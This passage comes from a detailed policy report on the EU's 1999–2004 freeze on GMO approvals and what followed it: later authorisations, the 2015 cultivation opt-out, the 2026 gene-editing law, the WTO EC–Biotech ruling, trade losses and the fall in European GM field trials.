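The Commission approved the sweetcorn under the 1997 novel foods law instead of the new authorisation procedure, because the application was already at a late stage. Only the labelling and traceability requirements came from the 2003 regulations.

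SeedQuest's account names the countries on each side in April 2004. Comparing them with the declarations of June 1999 shows how far the new rules had changed countries' positions. The figures are the number of votes each country had in the Council.

| Position in June 1999 | For Bt11 in April 2004 | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend new authorisations | Italy 10 | France 10, Greece 5, Denmark 3, Luxembourg 2 | – |
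| No authorisation without proof of no harm | Netherlands 5, Sweden 4, Finland 3 | Austria 4 | Germany 10, Spain 8, Belgium 5 |
| Signed neither declaration | United Kingdom 10, Ireland 3 | Portugal 5 | – |
| Total | 35 | 29 | 23 |

Four of the twelve governments that had signed a declaration voted in favour. Of the five that had asked specifically for labelling and traceability, only Italy did, and Italy had changed government in 2001, so even that vote may have had little to do with the rules. The proposal fell 27 votes short of the 62 it needed. It was also about as easy a case as the Commission could have picked, because the product was a tinned or fresh vegetable that nobody was asking to grow in Europe. In *Euro GM moratorium ends*, Scott quotes Johan Vanhemelrijck of EuropaBio, the industry association, calling the approval "a step forward, but not really a very big one".

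### Imports yes, votes no

The Commission approved NK603 maize for import in July 2004, again after a deadlock, and in March 2005 it restated that it would decide each application on its own evidence, according to Times Higher Education (2005). Even renewals were delayed. The Commission had to send its proposal to renew the permission for Bt11 products to the ministers in June 2010, according to EU Monitor's *Proposal for a Council Decision renewing the authorisation for continued marketing* (2010). It granted the renewal itself the next month.

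By April 2015 the EU had authorised 58 GMOs for food and feed. In a review that month, the Commission acknowledged that it had adopted these authorisations under the 2003 regulation without a supporting committee vote. Lawmakers had designed this final step for exceptional cases, but it had become the normal way to approve a GMO.

Deadlock suited many governments, because their livestock farmers needed imported soy and maize but their voters disliked GM food. A minister who abstained or voted against approval could still get the imports and let the Commission take the blame. In 2015 the Commission tried to end this by proposing to let each country ban approved GM food and feed on its own territory, which would have made ministers responsible for the choice. The European Parliament rejected the proposal by 577 votes to 75.

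Ministers could reach a qualified majority when they wanted to. In January 2004, with the new framework in place, the Commission told member states to withdraw their nine national safeguard bans, all of which its scientists had found unjustified, according to Times Higher Education (2004). In June 2005 the Commission asked environment ministers to make five countries lift eight bans, but the ministers rejected all eight proposals by a qualified majority, under the easier rejection rule the new laws had introduced.

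### Crops that Europeans may grow

The new system failed to produce decisions on cultivation. MON810, a Monsanto maize that makes its own insecticide against the corn borer, got its EU approval on 22 April 1998, before the freeze and before every law in the timeline above. It is now the only GM crop that European farmers grow commercially, mostly in Spain. Monsanto applied to renew the approval in 2007 and EFSA gave a favourable opinion in 2009, but governments deadlocked and the Commission did not decide. The 1998 approval stays valid as long as the renewal is pending.

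The Commission did approve BASF's Amflora potato, modified to produce a purer starch for industry, in March 2010, almost 14 years after the application went in through Sweden in 1996. The Commission's scientific committee had supported it in 2002, and ministers had deadlocked in 2007. Farmers planted small areas for two seasons before BASF withdrew it from Europe. In December 2013 the EU's General Court annulled the approval on procedural grounds in a case brought by Hungary. The Commission had obtained a new EFSA opinion but had not put its revised proposal back to the member states' committees before approving the potato.

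Of the 11 applications pending in January 2004 that included cultivation, Amflora's is the only one that ever won approval for growing.

Maize 1507 came closest to approval after that. Its developer, Pioneer, applied in Spain in July 2001 for permission to grow it in Europe. After years without a decision, Pioneer sued, and in 2013 the General Court ruled that the Commission had unlawfully failed to act. When ministers voted in February 2014, 19 of the 28 governments opposed the maize and five supported it. Under the weighted voting rules that was not enough to reject it, so the Commission was legally required to approve it, but did not.

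Since 2011, in most new cases, the Commission "may" adopt a proposal after a deadlock, whereas the older procedure required it to. This change removed much of the legal pressure that had ended the freeze.

### The opt-out of 2015

In July 2010 the Commission proposed letting each country decide whether to allow GM crops to be grown. The EU would still authorise crops one by one after a favourable risk assessment, according to Farming News' *Questions and Answers on the EU's new approach*. Parliament and ministers took until March 2015 to adopt the change, as Directive 2015/412.

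The safeguard clause had allowed national bans only on evidence of risk. The 2015 directive lets governments restrict cultivation for other reasons that do not contradict EFSA's risk assessment, including land use, farm policy and social or economic effects. A government can also ask the company to leave its territory out of the application, and the company usually agrees. By the October 2015 deadline for existing and pending crops, 17 countries and four regions had opted out.

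The opt-out made national bans lawful and calmed the dispute between Brussels and the capitals, but it did not get any new crop approved. If national politics had been the only obstacle, it should have freed up the votes, because a government that could keep a crop off its own fields had no obvious reason to stop Spanish farmers from planting it. In March 2017, however, governments voted on renewing MON810 maize and on approving two others, Bt11 and 1507, for cultivation, and deadlocked on all three. The Commission could have approved them itself but did not, so Bt11, whose sweetcorn had ended the freeze 13 years earlier, still could not be grown in Europe.

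### Gene editing

The 2001 directive had a definition problem that nobody could have fully foreseen. It exempted organisms made with older techniques that had a long safety record, such as treating seeds with radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations. Gene editing came later, and its best-known tool, CRISPR, dates from 2012. It changes DNA at a chosen point, often without adding a gene from another species. On 25 July 2018, the Court of Justice ruled that the exemption did not cover gene-edited plants. A plant with one edited letter of DNA would therefore need the same authorisation as Bt-176, even though a plant with hundreds of random mutations from radiation needed none.

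Member states asked the Commission for a study, which appeared in April 2021 and concluded that the GMO laws were not fit for gene-edited plants. The risk assessment was costly. Laboratories also often can't distinguish an edited plant from one with the same natural mutation, so the authorities could not reliably enforce the labelling and tracing rules that governments had insisted on in 1999.

The Commission proposed a new law in July 2023. Negotiators from Parliament and EU governments reached a provisional deal in December 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* (2026), and the law passed on 17 June 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) covers plants with targeted mutations or with added genetic material that breeders could have introduced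 by crossing. It sorts them into two categories.

Category 1 plants are those that could also have arisen in nature or through conventional breeding. The law limits the size and number of changes, and fully exempts plants within those limits from the GMO rules. Food from these plants needs no GM label, though seed does, and a public database will list every such plant. Organic farmers may not use them for now. Plants intended to tolerate herbicides or produce a known insecticide do not qualify, so gene-edited versions of the crops that Europeans fought over in the 1990s would be excluded.

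Category 2 covers all other plants under the law. These still need authorisation, labels and tracing, and countries can still ban their cultivation. But an approval will normally last indefinitely after its first renewal, which loosens the ten-year limit set in 2001. Applied Microbiology International, a learned society, describes a pending proposal to end time limits for modified microorganisms as well.

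The law also changes who can block a decision. Checking whether a plant belongs in category 1 requires only a comparison with the technical criteria, not a risk assessment. If the check takes place at EU level, the Commission consults the member states but is not bound by their opinion, so the deadlock that has held up GM crops since 1999 can't arise there. Member states had not reached a qualified majority to approve a GM crop for growing since the freeze, but they reached one to take a large class of edited plants out of the voting procedure.

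As of December 2026 the law is in force but does not yet apply. The European Commission says it will apply from 17 July 2028, ten years after the court ruling. Until then, edited plants remain under the existing GMO rules. The Commission still has to adopt detailed rules on what applicants must submit.

Opponents are trying to stop it before then. Slovakia has sued the Parliament and the Council at the Court of Justice, and a German organic breeding association and others have brought a separate case, according to GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules*. BIO AUSTRIA (2026), the Austrian organic farmers' association, wants Austria, which voted against the law, to support the Slovak case. It argues that the law violates the precautionary principle and restricts people's freedom to choose. In AgNavigator's *EU embraces ‘product-based’ gene editing rules*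 (2026), Luigi Tozzi of the consumer group Safe Food Advocacy Europe says category 1 would consist of "invisible and undetectable" plants. The critics have a point about labelling, since shoppers lose the information that governments once held up approvals for nearly five years to get. The counterargument is that a label is of little use if nobody can check it.

Supporters of gene editing also criticize the law. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) lists among the law's remaining limits the exclusions from category 1, the ban in organic farming, and the lack of an equivalent route for farm animals and microorganisms.

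### A durable safety system, or rules that governments won't apply?

There is a good case that the freeze left Europe with a strict system that has lasted. The laws of 2001 to 2003 still govern GM crops more than 20 years later. The 2026 law leaves those laws unchanged for plants with genes from species they could not breed with, on the ground that there is no indication the laws need adapting. EFSA still does the risk assessments. Dozens of GM products have passed through the system and entered the European food chain with the labelling and traceability that Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg had asked for. Companies complained about the delays but kept applying, so they evidently thought an approval was worth having.

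The case against the rules' importance is that safety assessments have had little influence on what governments do. Under the 1990 directive, the Commission's plant scientists gave opinions on 17 GM plants and objected to one. EFSA later supported MON810, Bt11 and 1507 for cultivation, but most governments voted against them or abstained. Stricter assessment was supposed to make approvals acceptable, but governments' votes hardly followed the assessments under either system. Even the campaign coalition behind the German case, quoted in GMWatch's *Lawsuit filed with European Court of Justice against new genetic engineering regulation*, attributes the near-absence of GM crops in Europe to opposition from consumers and the market.

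Both accounts are right about part of the system. The rules work for imports because the Commission is willing to approve a product without the governments' support. For cultivation, the second account fits much better. The laws, assessors and voting procedure are largely the same for both, so they cannot explain the difference. The politics differ, because refusing imports would have hurt European livestock farmers and angered trading partners, while refusing to let farmers grow a maize did no harm that most governments' voters would notice.

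The June 1999 declarations presented the freeze as a response to missing rules, and for a few governments it may have been. France, Austria and several others objected to the crops themselves, and better rules could not remove that objection. A pause on AI releases meant to last "until proper rules are in place" could have the same problem. If some of its supporters objected to the models themselves, passing a law would satisfy only the others. The pause would then end only if some institution had the power to lift it and was willing to take the blame.

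## What did the trade dispute over the freeze decide?

In September 2006 a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel reported that the freeze had broken international trade law, because the EU had left applications undecided for years without a good reason. The panel did not say that Europe had to accept GM food. By then the EU had been approving GMOs again for more than two years.

### The complaint

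The United States and Canada began the case on 13 May 2003, and Argentina followed a day later. Egypt also complained but then withdrew, according to *GMO Trade Wars* (2005). The three remaining countries grew GM crops on about 62 million hectares that year. Talks with the EU failed, and in August the WTO set up one panel to hear all three complaints, numbered DS291, DS292 and DS293.

The complainants challenged the general halt to approvals, the delays to 27 individual applications, and the safeguard bans that six member states kept on GMOs the EU had already approved. They did not challenge the approval law itself. In USTR's *First Submission of the United States* (2004), the American government accepted that the EU could require approval and asked only that it "allow its own approval procedures to run their course".

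This was a clever way to frame the case because it let the Americans rely on the EU's own scientists. The Americans counted nine applications that had stalled at the Commission after both the sponsoring country and the EU's plant scientists had given favourable opinions. Two were for Monsanto cottons. The scientists found no evidence of likely harm from them in July 1998, but the member states' committee rejected the draft approvals in February 1999. The Commission should then have sent the drafts to the ministers but never did.

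### The moratorium that officially did not exist

The EU denied that there was a moratorium. It also argued that a practice with no formal or informal instrument behind it was not a "measure" that another country could challenge at the WTO.

The complainants answered by quoting EU officials. In June 2000 David Byrne, the health commissioner, had spoken of "a complete standstill" and a de facto moratorium. In October 2001 Margot Wallström, the environment commissioner, reportedly called the freeze an illegal and arbitrary line in the sand. She also said that many of the 13 pending products were varieties of the 11 already approved, and that no science showed them to be more dangerous. A Commission working paper from the same month used the words "de facto moratorium". In July 2003, two months after the complaint, a Council secretariat document still discussed how to lift "the current moratorium".

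USTR chose these quotations to win a case, but they are hard to dismiss. The panel found that a general moratorium had existed. According to a summary by InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental treaties, the panel held that a group of five member states, the Commission, or both had prevented approvals by acting or failing to act.

The denial also made the EU's defence harder, because the EU could not easily give reasons for a policy it said it didn't have. The panel had to infer some of the possible reasons from the EU's submissions.

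### What counts as undue delay?

The deciding rule is in the WTO's Agreement on Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures (SPS Agreement), which covers measures to protect people, animals and plants from unsafe food, pests and disease. Article 8 and Annex C require governments to ensure that approval procedures "are undertaken and completed without undue delay". No WTO panel had interpreted those words before this case.

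Oliva and Zarrilli (2007), in *WTO Panel Report on the "EC–Biotech" Case*, a paper for the UN's trade and development body, explain how the panel interpreted "undue delay". The term means an unjustifiable loss of time, so the reason for a delay matters more than its length. A government may take as long as it reasonably needs to be confident that a product meets its requirements. The panel found undue delay in 24 of the 27 applications. One exception was a GM potato that had been waiting for more than seven years, apparently the starch potato that the Commission approved as Amflora in 2010.

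The panel then considered whether the general freeze had a good enough reason behind it. One possible reason was the one that five governments had given in June 1999, that the existing rules were inadequate and approvals should wait for better ones. The panel rejected this on two grounds:

- The labelling and tracing rules were not yet law. They were therefore not EU requirements, and the EU could not justify a delay by the need to check whether products met them.
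- If the EU thought such requirements were essential, it could have attached them as conditions to each approval.

The second ground is more convincing for labelling than for tracing. The Commission could have told Monsanto how to label a bag of seed, but it would have struggled to use Monsanto's licence to make every grain trader, miller and food company keep records, as the 2003 regulation did. Still, this objection would not have saved the freeze, which also held up products for which tracing through the food chain hardly mattered, such as cotton grown for fibre.

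The other possible reason was that the science was still developing and the EU wanted to be careful. The panel agreed that the rule allowed caution, but only within reasonable limits, since otherwise caution would "swallow the discipline". Incomplete evidence did not prevent a government from making a decision, because the SPS Agreement lets governments restrict a product provisionally when the evidence is insufficient, provided they look for more evidence and review the restriction within a reasonable time.

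### Findings on the freeze, the applications and the bans

| What the complainants challenged | Finding | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The general freeze, June 1999 to August 2003 | Unlawful | Undue delay |
| Delays to 27 individual applications | Unlawful for 24 | Undue delay |
| Safeguard bans in Austria, France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg | All unlawful | Not based on a risk assessment |

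The complainants also argued that the freeze had no scientific basis and was a disguised trade barrier, but these claims failed. The panel treated the freeze as a procedural choice to delay final decisions, not as a health measure, and the EU therefore never had to defend it scientifically. A formal ban on new GMOs would probably have needed a scientific defence, so the freeze's informality gave the EU some legal protection, though not enough to win.

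The national bans did face the scientific test, and all of them failed. USTR's submission goes through them country by country, including Austria's bans on three kinds of maize, France's on two kinds of oilseed rape, and Italy's on four kinds of maize. The EU defended the bans at the WTO even though its own scientific committees had found them unjustified.

The EU argued that the bans were provisional measures, which governments can take when scientific evidence is insufficient. It said that whether evidence is sufficient depends partly on how much protection a government wants for its people. The panel disagreed, finding that evidence was insufficient only if it did not allow an adequate risk assessment, and the EU had already carried out such assessments for these crops. Governments could rely on minority scientific opinions, but only ones that formed part of a risk assessment.

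Oliva and Zarrilli worry that, under this reasoning, once one country completes a risk assessment, every other country might lose the right to take provisional measures against the same product. They contrast the panel's approach with an earlier dispute over hormone-treated beef, in which the WTO's Appellate Body seemed to leave governments more room. The Appellate Body never ruled on the panel's reasoning because the EU did not appeal, although some member states and campaign groups wanted it to.

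### What the panel left undecided

The panel said it had not examined whether GM products are safe, whether they are "like" conventional products, or whether the EU may require approval before sale, according to *From 800 pages to 1* (2006), a summary of its interim conclusions. It also had not examined whether the EU's product-by-product assessments complied with WTO law, or whether the EU's scientific committees had reached the right conclusions. Telos' *GMO's, WTO and the EU* describes the limits of the dispute in much the same way.

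The Americans won a ruling that the freeze was illegal, but the EU kept its approval system. Oliva and Zarrilli think many people had hoped the panel would settle the argument over GM safety, which was never likely because none of the complainants had asked it to strike down the approval law.

The panel also avoided deciding whether the precautionary principle is a general rule of international law, calling its legal status "unsettled" and saying there was no need to resolve it. The EU had asked the panel to take account of the Biosafety Protocol, a treaty on trade in living GMOs that refers to precaution and that 135 parties had ratified by early 2007. The panel held that it had to do so only if the treaty bound every WTO member. The United States had not signed it, and Argentina and Canada had signed but not ratified it. WTO members will rarely all belong to the same environmental treaty,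 so trade lawyer Brendan McGivern said the ruling had made this way of bringing such treaties into WTO disputes "a dead letter", according to Our World Is Not for Sale's *Final GMO panel limits application of MEAs in future WTO disputes*.

### What did exporters lose?

The most common estimate is that the freeze cost American maize growers $300 million a year. It comes from the industry, which wanted the market reopened. The Congressional Research Service's *Agricultural Biotechnology* (2010) repeats the estimate and gives US agriculture department data that seem to support it. US maize exports to the EU averaged about $300 million a year in the three years before the freeze and fell to less than a tenth of that during it.

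The industry estimate in effect attributes the whole loss to the freeze, but the loss began earlier. According to the Pew Initiative on Food and Biotechnology, American exporters largely stopped shipping bulk maize to the EU from 1997, the year before the freeze began, because the shipments contained unapproved varieties. Spain and Portugal together had been buying about 1.75 million tons a year. In the 1998–99 season, Spain bought less than a tenth of what it had the year before, and Portugal bought none.

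The gap between American and European approvals therefore closed the market first, and the freeze kept it closed by preventing the gap from shrinking. The cost of the freeze is the trade that would have returned if the EU had kept approving new varieties, which is some unknown amount less than $300 million a year. Exporters could also sell the maize elsewhere, and Europe had taken only about 4% of US maize exports before 1997.

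Canada's figure needs even more caution. When Canada settled its case, it said its exports of canola (a type of oilseed rape) to Europe had peaked at $425 million in 1994, according to Technology Networks' *Canada and European Communities End WTO Dispute on GMOs*. That was an exceptionally good year, four years before the freeze, so the figure reflects what Canadian farmers hoped to win back more than what the freeze cost them.

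The best evidence that the freeze itself reduced trade comes from *Trade Impact of European Measures on GMOs Condemned by the WTO Panel* (Disdier and Fontagné, 2009), by two economists with no obvious stake in the case. They wrote that nobody had yet put a monetary value on the losses, six years after the complaint. They used a gravity equation, a standard model that predicts trade between two countries from factors such as the size of their economies and the distance between them, to test whether exports of maize, cotton, oilseed rape and maize gluten to the EU were lower than expected when a European restriction applied. The model allowed for changes in each country in each year, so that a general shift in prices would not be mistaken for an effect of GMO policy.

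They found that the general freeze, the delays to individual products, and the national bans in Germany, Italy and Greece each reduced exports from the complaining countries. They also say their method separates the effect of policy from the effect of consumers rejecting GM food. This is difficult because supermarkets were dropping GM ingredients in the same years, so some of the measured effect may be due to consumers.

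Disdier and Fontagné also found that restrictions in New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland reduced the three complainants' exports, but nobody took those countries to the WTO. They found that Brazil lost exports to Europe too, though it did not complain. They suggest that governments choose their cases partly by the size of the market they might win.

Much of the trade continued during the freeze. In 2004, the EU bought more than half of all US exports of maize by-products such as gluten feed. This trade was disrupted only after the freeze, when shipments contained traces of GM maize that the EU had not approved. The EU allowed no such traces, and the Congressional Research Service reports that this policy had blocked gluten exports since 2007. European feed companies also complained, because feed was scarce and expensive.

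### Countries that held back to protect sales to Europe

The freeze also influenced what farmers outside Europe grew. The Pew Initiative on Food and Biotechnology found that American soybean producers were reluctant to introduce new GM varieties without European approval because the EU was too important a customer. The EU bought 11.7% of US soybean exports in 2004. Soy exporters had learned from what happened to maize, and they could hold back without losing much because the EU had already approved the main GM variety.

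Poorer countries faced a harder choice. In autumn 2002, when nearly three million Zambians were starving, according to the US Trade Representative, Zambia refused American food aid because it contained GM maize. Its agriculture minister, Mundia Sikatana, said the government feared losing its export market in Europe. Zimbabwe and Mozambique accepted GM maize only if it was milled first, so that nobody could plant it. Milling delayed deliveries and made the maize spoil faster.

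These cases come from the American submission to the panel, in which the United States tried to show that the freeze did harm well beyond the complainants. The United States also blamed Europe for restrictions on GM seed in most of Africa, but the evidence for that is thinner. One minister's remark does not establish the motives of a whole government, let alone a continent. The milling requirement fits a fear for exports, since it prevented GM maize from being planted but still let people eat it, though a government worried about its own crops would have done the same. Several African countries also based strict rules on the Biosafety Protocol, as Oliva and Zarrilli note, and might have adopted them without the freeze.

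GM farming grew quickly elsewhere. By 2006, farmers in 22 countries were growing GM crops on 102 million hectares, about 60 times the 1996 area, and more than 40% of that land was in developing countries. South Africa was the only African country among the 22. The freeze may well have slowed GM crops in countries that depended on European buyers, but it did not stop their spread worldwide.

### After the ruling

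WTO members adopted the panel's report on 21 November 2006. On 18 December the Commission asked member states to make Austria lift its bans on two kinds of GM maize, and a large majority refused. Of the 25 countries, only the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, the Czech Republic and Sweden supported the Commission. The next day the EU told the WTO that it intended to comply with the ruling.

The parties agreed on a deadline of November 2007 and then extended it. In January 2008 the United States asked for permission to retaliate, which usually means raising tariffs on the other side's goods. The EU objected, which sent the question to an arbitrator. In February both sides asked the arbitrator to stop work, under a deal that lets the United States restart the process. According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States wanted to try to normalise trade first. Senator Chuck Grassley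 of Iowa, a maize-growing state, would have preferred a harder line but accepted that retaliation might not succeed.

Canada and Argentina won their case but then accepted modest settlements. The European Commission announced Canada's agreement in *Commission Press Release (IP/09/1142), 15 July 2009*, and Argentina signed a similar one in March 2010. Under both agreements, officials would meet twice a year to discuss pending applications, renewals and other obstacles to trade in GM products.

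The American case never formally ended. At a WTO meeting in December 2010, the EU said it had authorised 34 GMOs since the panel began, and the United States replied that the EU had approved none since August (WTO 2010). USTR still listed the dispute as pending in September 2026.

Delays and complaints about them continued. In 2016 the European Ombudsman, Emily O'Reilly, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, found that between 2012 and 2014 the Commission had repeatedly missed its legal deadline for deciding on GMO imports. She called this maladministration, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Does EU's delay in approving GMO imports constitute 'maladministration?'* (2016).

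### Did the case end the freeze?

The ruling cannot have ended the freeze, because it came 28 months after the Commission approved the Bt11 sweetcorn. The complaint is a more plausible cause. The EU, which appeared at the WTO as the European Communities (2004), filed its first written defence on 17 May 2004, two days before that approval. Approving a product also helped the EU's legal position. According to the campaign group Oakland Institute's *Summary of the conclusions and recommendations*, the panel's interim report made no recommendation on the general freeze because the EU had since approved a relevant product. The final report told the EU to end the freeze only "if, and to the extent that," it still existed.

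But the Commission had wanted to restart approvals since 2000 and had proposed the labelling and tracing laws nearly two years before the complaint. Bt11 also reached ministers just as those laws came into force. The complaint probably made the Commission keener to act quickly and may have brought the first approval forward by some months. There is little sign that it changed the minds of the governments that had blocked approvals.

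The case had the least effect on the national bans, which the panel had judged most severely. All of them had failed the scientific test, but member states went on protecting them. The ruling did not get farmers new crops either. About ten years after the freeze began, the industry association EuropaBio still spoke of a "de facto moratorium" and complained that the EU had not cleared a single new GM crop for cultivation, according to Bionity's *Changes in biotech regulations must not be an attempt to further delay*.

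## What happened to GMO research that stayed legal?

Research on GM crops stayed legal in Europe throughout the freeze, but companies did much less of it, at least outdoors. Companies and laboratories applied to run 254 field trials of GM plants in 1998 and only 61 in 2001. In a survey of European organisations working on GMOs in early 2002, 39% had cancelled projects in the previous four years. Public laboratories were far more likely than companies to keep going. It is hard to say how much of the fall the freeze caused, because shoppers, supermarkets and vandals were discouraging the same work at the same time.

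### What the numbers measure

The main evidence is a review that the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house science service, published in March 2003. The JRC worked on it with the Fraunhofer Institute for Systems and Innovation Research, a German applied-research body, and Hohenheim University. Between February and April 2002 the researchers surveyed companies, universities and public research centres by questionnaire and interview, according to Times Higher Education's *Lack of information and public scepticism on agricultural biotechnology* (2003), a reprint of the Commission's press release. They also analysed the EU's database of notifications, the applications that anyone planning a field trial had to file.

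News reports of the review gave falls of 76%, 80% and 87%, and they did not always agree on what had fallen.

Notifications for trials of GM plants fell 76% between 1998 and 2001. *A decade of European field trials with genetically modified plants* (2004), by Lheureux and Menrad, who also co-wrote the review, examines each of the 1,687 notifications from the previous decade. It counts 61 for 2001, while a Commission figure that includes other modified organisms is 88.

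The 87% figure extends the same count to 2002. GMWatch's *Europe sees sharp decline in GMO research* (2003), a reprint of a Nature Biotechnology article, estimates 33 notifications for that year. That estimate was too low, since the European Commission's *GMO field trials in Europe and worldwide* (2008) puts the 2002 total at 56, which would make the fall about 78%.

The 80% figure comes from the Fraunhofer Institute, which announced a fall of "about 80 per cent" in field trials since 1998, according to *Strong decrease in field trials with genetically modified plants in the EU*, a notice from CORDIS, the EU's research news service. It looks like a rounding of the 76% decline. Times Higher Education's *Putting GM trials back on the table* (2003) wrongly reported it as an 80% fall in research projects, and Bionity's *Dramatic fall in EU genetically modified organism research, says report*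 made the same mistake with the 76%. The survey took place only once, so it can't give a percentage fall for research as a whole.

The trials also declined more slowly than the notifications did. The average notification covered 2.6 years, so many trials from 1998 were still running in 2000.

### Who cancelled projects, and why

*The regulatory regime and its impact on innovation activities in agro-food biotechnology* (Menrad, 2004) gives the survey results by type of organisation.

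| Type of organisation | Number that replied | Cancelled GMO projects in the previous four years |
|---|---|---|
| Large companies (over 500 staff) | 28 | 67.5% |
| Small and medium-sized companies | 33 | 54.5% |
| University institutes | 44 | 25% |
| Public research institutes | 37 | 21.6% |
| All, including others | 165 | 38.8% |

These percentages count an organisation as having cancelled if it dropped even one project, and a large company has more projects to drop than a university institute. The survey did not measure how much money or work the cancellations involved. Companies also abandon projects in normal times, and there is no comparable figure for an earlier period or for American companies.

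The gap between companies and public bodies is more informative. Company size can't fully explain it, because small companies were about twice as likely as university institutes to have cancelled something.

Companies and public researchers also gave different reasons. Companies mostly blamed unclear law, low public acceptance and an uncertain market. Around 22% of all respondents gave legal uncertainty as the main reason, according to CORDIS's *EU sees marked decrease in GM crop field trials*. Universities and public institutes tended to cite a lack of funding or doubts about whether the science would work. Few respondents in any group blamed patents, a lack of experienced staff or trouble finding a partner.

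Politics may still have affected public laboratories through their grants. Joyce Tait, who directed a research centre on genomics and innovation at Edinburgh University, told Nature Biotechnology that the EU's research programme contained very little to encourage GM science. She thought the Commission was reluctant to propose such work because the European Parliament had to approve the programme.

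*Future pipeline of GMOs in the European Union* (Menrad and Menrad, 2003) reports that public institutions ran more than 60% of the GMO projects in the laboratory phase, while large companies filed 65% of the notifications for field trials. The steepest measured fall was in field trials, the stage closest to the market, where most of the work belonged to organisations that needed sales.

### From blocked sales to less research

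A GM crop took 8 to 12 years to develop, including five or six years of field trials. A company choosing a project in 1999 therefore had to guess whether Europe would be approving crops between 2007 and 2011. The JRC's review concluded that the freeze and public rejection together had sharply reduced the likely return on developing a GM crop. Tait called the companies' response "rational behavior" because they were waiting for the new rules.

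The freeze even held back a crop that Europe had already approved. Spanish farmers could legally plant Bt-176 maize from 1998, but until 2002 they grew it on only 20,000 to 25,000 hectares, about 4 to 5% of the country's maize land. Menrad attributes the small area to Syngenta, which voluntarily limited seed supply until the freeze ended.

A multinational that cancelled a project in Europe could continue it with trials in the United States, and large companies were already running trials there. Monsanto, DuPont and the German company Bayer CropScience together ran 48% of American GM trials. Lheureux and Menrad expected large companies to keep moving research, trials and sales out of the EU. Small companies, which made only 6% of European notifications to begin with, had fewer options, so they scaled down or waited.

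Lheureux and Menrad also feared a future "brain drain" of young plant scientists to the United States, but they gave no count of people leaving. The closest thing to a measurement is scientific publications. European publishing on biotechnology grew strongly between 1995–96 and 1999–2000, but plant biotechnology alone lost ground relative to the other branches. Menrad and Lheureux both linked this to legal uncertainty over GMO sales. However, papers published in 1999 usually report experiments from before the freeze, so most of that decline must have other causes, which may include the dispute over Bt-176.

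The last step in the mechanism is a shortage of products once approvals restart. There was no immediate shortage, because a backlog of applications was already waiting, but one appeared among crops at earlier stages of development. In 2003 the JRC's review listed crops expected to reach the European market between 2008 and 2012, based on what companies and laboratories had recently tested in European fields. To meet that schedule, the crops needed to be in variety registration trials, one of the last steps before sale, by 2007. The Commission's 2008 study checked the list's 20 combinations of crop and trait, such as fungus-resistant wheat and virus-resistant tomatoes, and found that only the Amflora potato had reached those trials.

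The review's forecast for 2003 to 2007 was much more accurate. It rested on products that were awaiting approval in Europe or on sale elsewhere, and more than half of its 18 combinations were on the European market by 2007. Europe had approved some of them before the freeze. Generally, crops that companies had finished developing still reached the market, but very few of those in European trials progressed.

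Trials also covered a narrower range of crops. Notifications under the 1990 directive involved 68 plant species, but those under its 2001 replacement involved only 31 by the end of 2007. Maize rose from 26% of notifications to 57.5%, while vegetables other than potatoes fell from 8.8% to 1.4%. Companies had concentrated on crops for animal feed and industry, where shoppers' opinions mattered less.

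Public laboratories had cancelled fewer projects during the freeze, but their share of field trials fell afterwards. Research institutes filed about half of the notifications when the new directive came in and 15% in 2007, when large companies filed almost 80%. The Commission's study suggests several reasons, including vandalism, a loss of scientific interest in genetic modification as it became routine, and the cost of preparing notifications and monitoring trials, which favoured applicants who could afford it.

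### Europe and the United States

American field trials continued at around 1,000 a year while Europe's collapsed. American rules required a new notification every year, while a European notification could cover several years. The annual counts therefore aren't equivalent, but the trends are still easy to compare.

| | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Trial notifications in 2002 | 56 | 1,141 |
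| Trial notifications in 2007 | 111 | 867 |
| Field trials of crops that make medical compounds | 16 notifications, 1991–2001 | 315 trials, January 1991 to June 2002 |
| Average time to approve a GM crop | 1,763 days, 1996–2015 | 1,321 days, 1988–1997; 2,467 days, 1998–2015 |

Medical crops are the clearest example of research that stayed in the laboratory. They made up 11% of European laboratory projects, so scientists there were interested in them. In the United States, most outdoor trials of these crops took place between 1999 and 2002, during Europe's freeze. Europe may have had fewer outdoor trials partly because its projects were at an earlier stage, but the freeze gave researchers no incentive to move faster.

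Patent rules also differed between Europe and the United States before the freeze. According to Menrad, American companies could patent GM crops, whereas Europe protected crop varieties through breeders' rights, which leave farmers and rival breeders freer to use the seed. Graff, Hochman and colleagues argue that patent protection, public research funding and safety approvals work together as one "policy paradigm". If so, approvals don't explain the whole gap between Europe and the United States. Companies would have had more reason to invest in the United States even if both had approved crops equally quickly.

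The approval times in *Trends in Genetically Engineered Crops' Approval Times* (Smart, Blum and Wesseler, 2016) give a misleading comparison after 1998, in which Europe appears faster than the United States. American times are measured from the start of field trials, while European times are measured from the application for market approval, which comes after the trials. The European average can also include only crops that were approved, not those that companies withdrew or that never received a decision.

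The change within the United States matters more. The average time to approval nearly doubled after 1997, to almost seven years, though the United States had no moratorium. Whatever slowed American approvals began at about the same time as Europe's freeze.

### Was the freeze the cause?

The drop in notifications matches the timing of the freeze fairly well. Notifications peaked in 1997 or 1998, depending on the count, and fell sharply from 1999. The drop matches changes in public opinion less well. Support for GM crops fell in almost every EU country between 1996 and 1999, while notifications were still rising for much of that time. After 1999 support steadied or recovered in nearly every country, but notifications kept falling until 2002.

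Supermarkets are harder to rule out as a cause of the fall in trials. They dropped GM ingredients at about the same time as approvals stopped, so companies deciding whether to continue a trial faced both problems at once. The survey can't separate the two, because a company that blamed an "uncertain market" could have meant shoppers, supermarkets or the lack of approvals. CORDIS published two accounts of the findings. One attributed the fall in trials to legal uncertainty, while the other, *Sceptical public leads biotech companies to turn their backs on EU*, attributed it to public opposition.

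Critics of the industry pointed instead to falling share prices. *Mass exodus of Europe's biotech companies from GM crops* (Carrell, 2003), an article in The Independent on Sunday, quoted a campaign group as saying that shares in leading American biotech companies had fallen 43% in 2002. Nervous investors may well have hurt some projects, but they should have hurt American trials at least as much, and those reached their highest number that year.

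A better test is to compare European countries, because the freeze applied to all of them.

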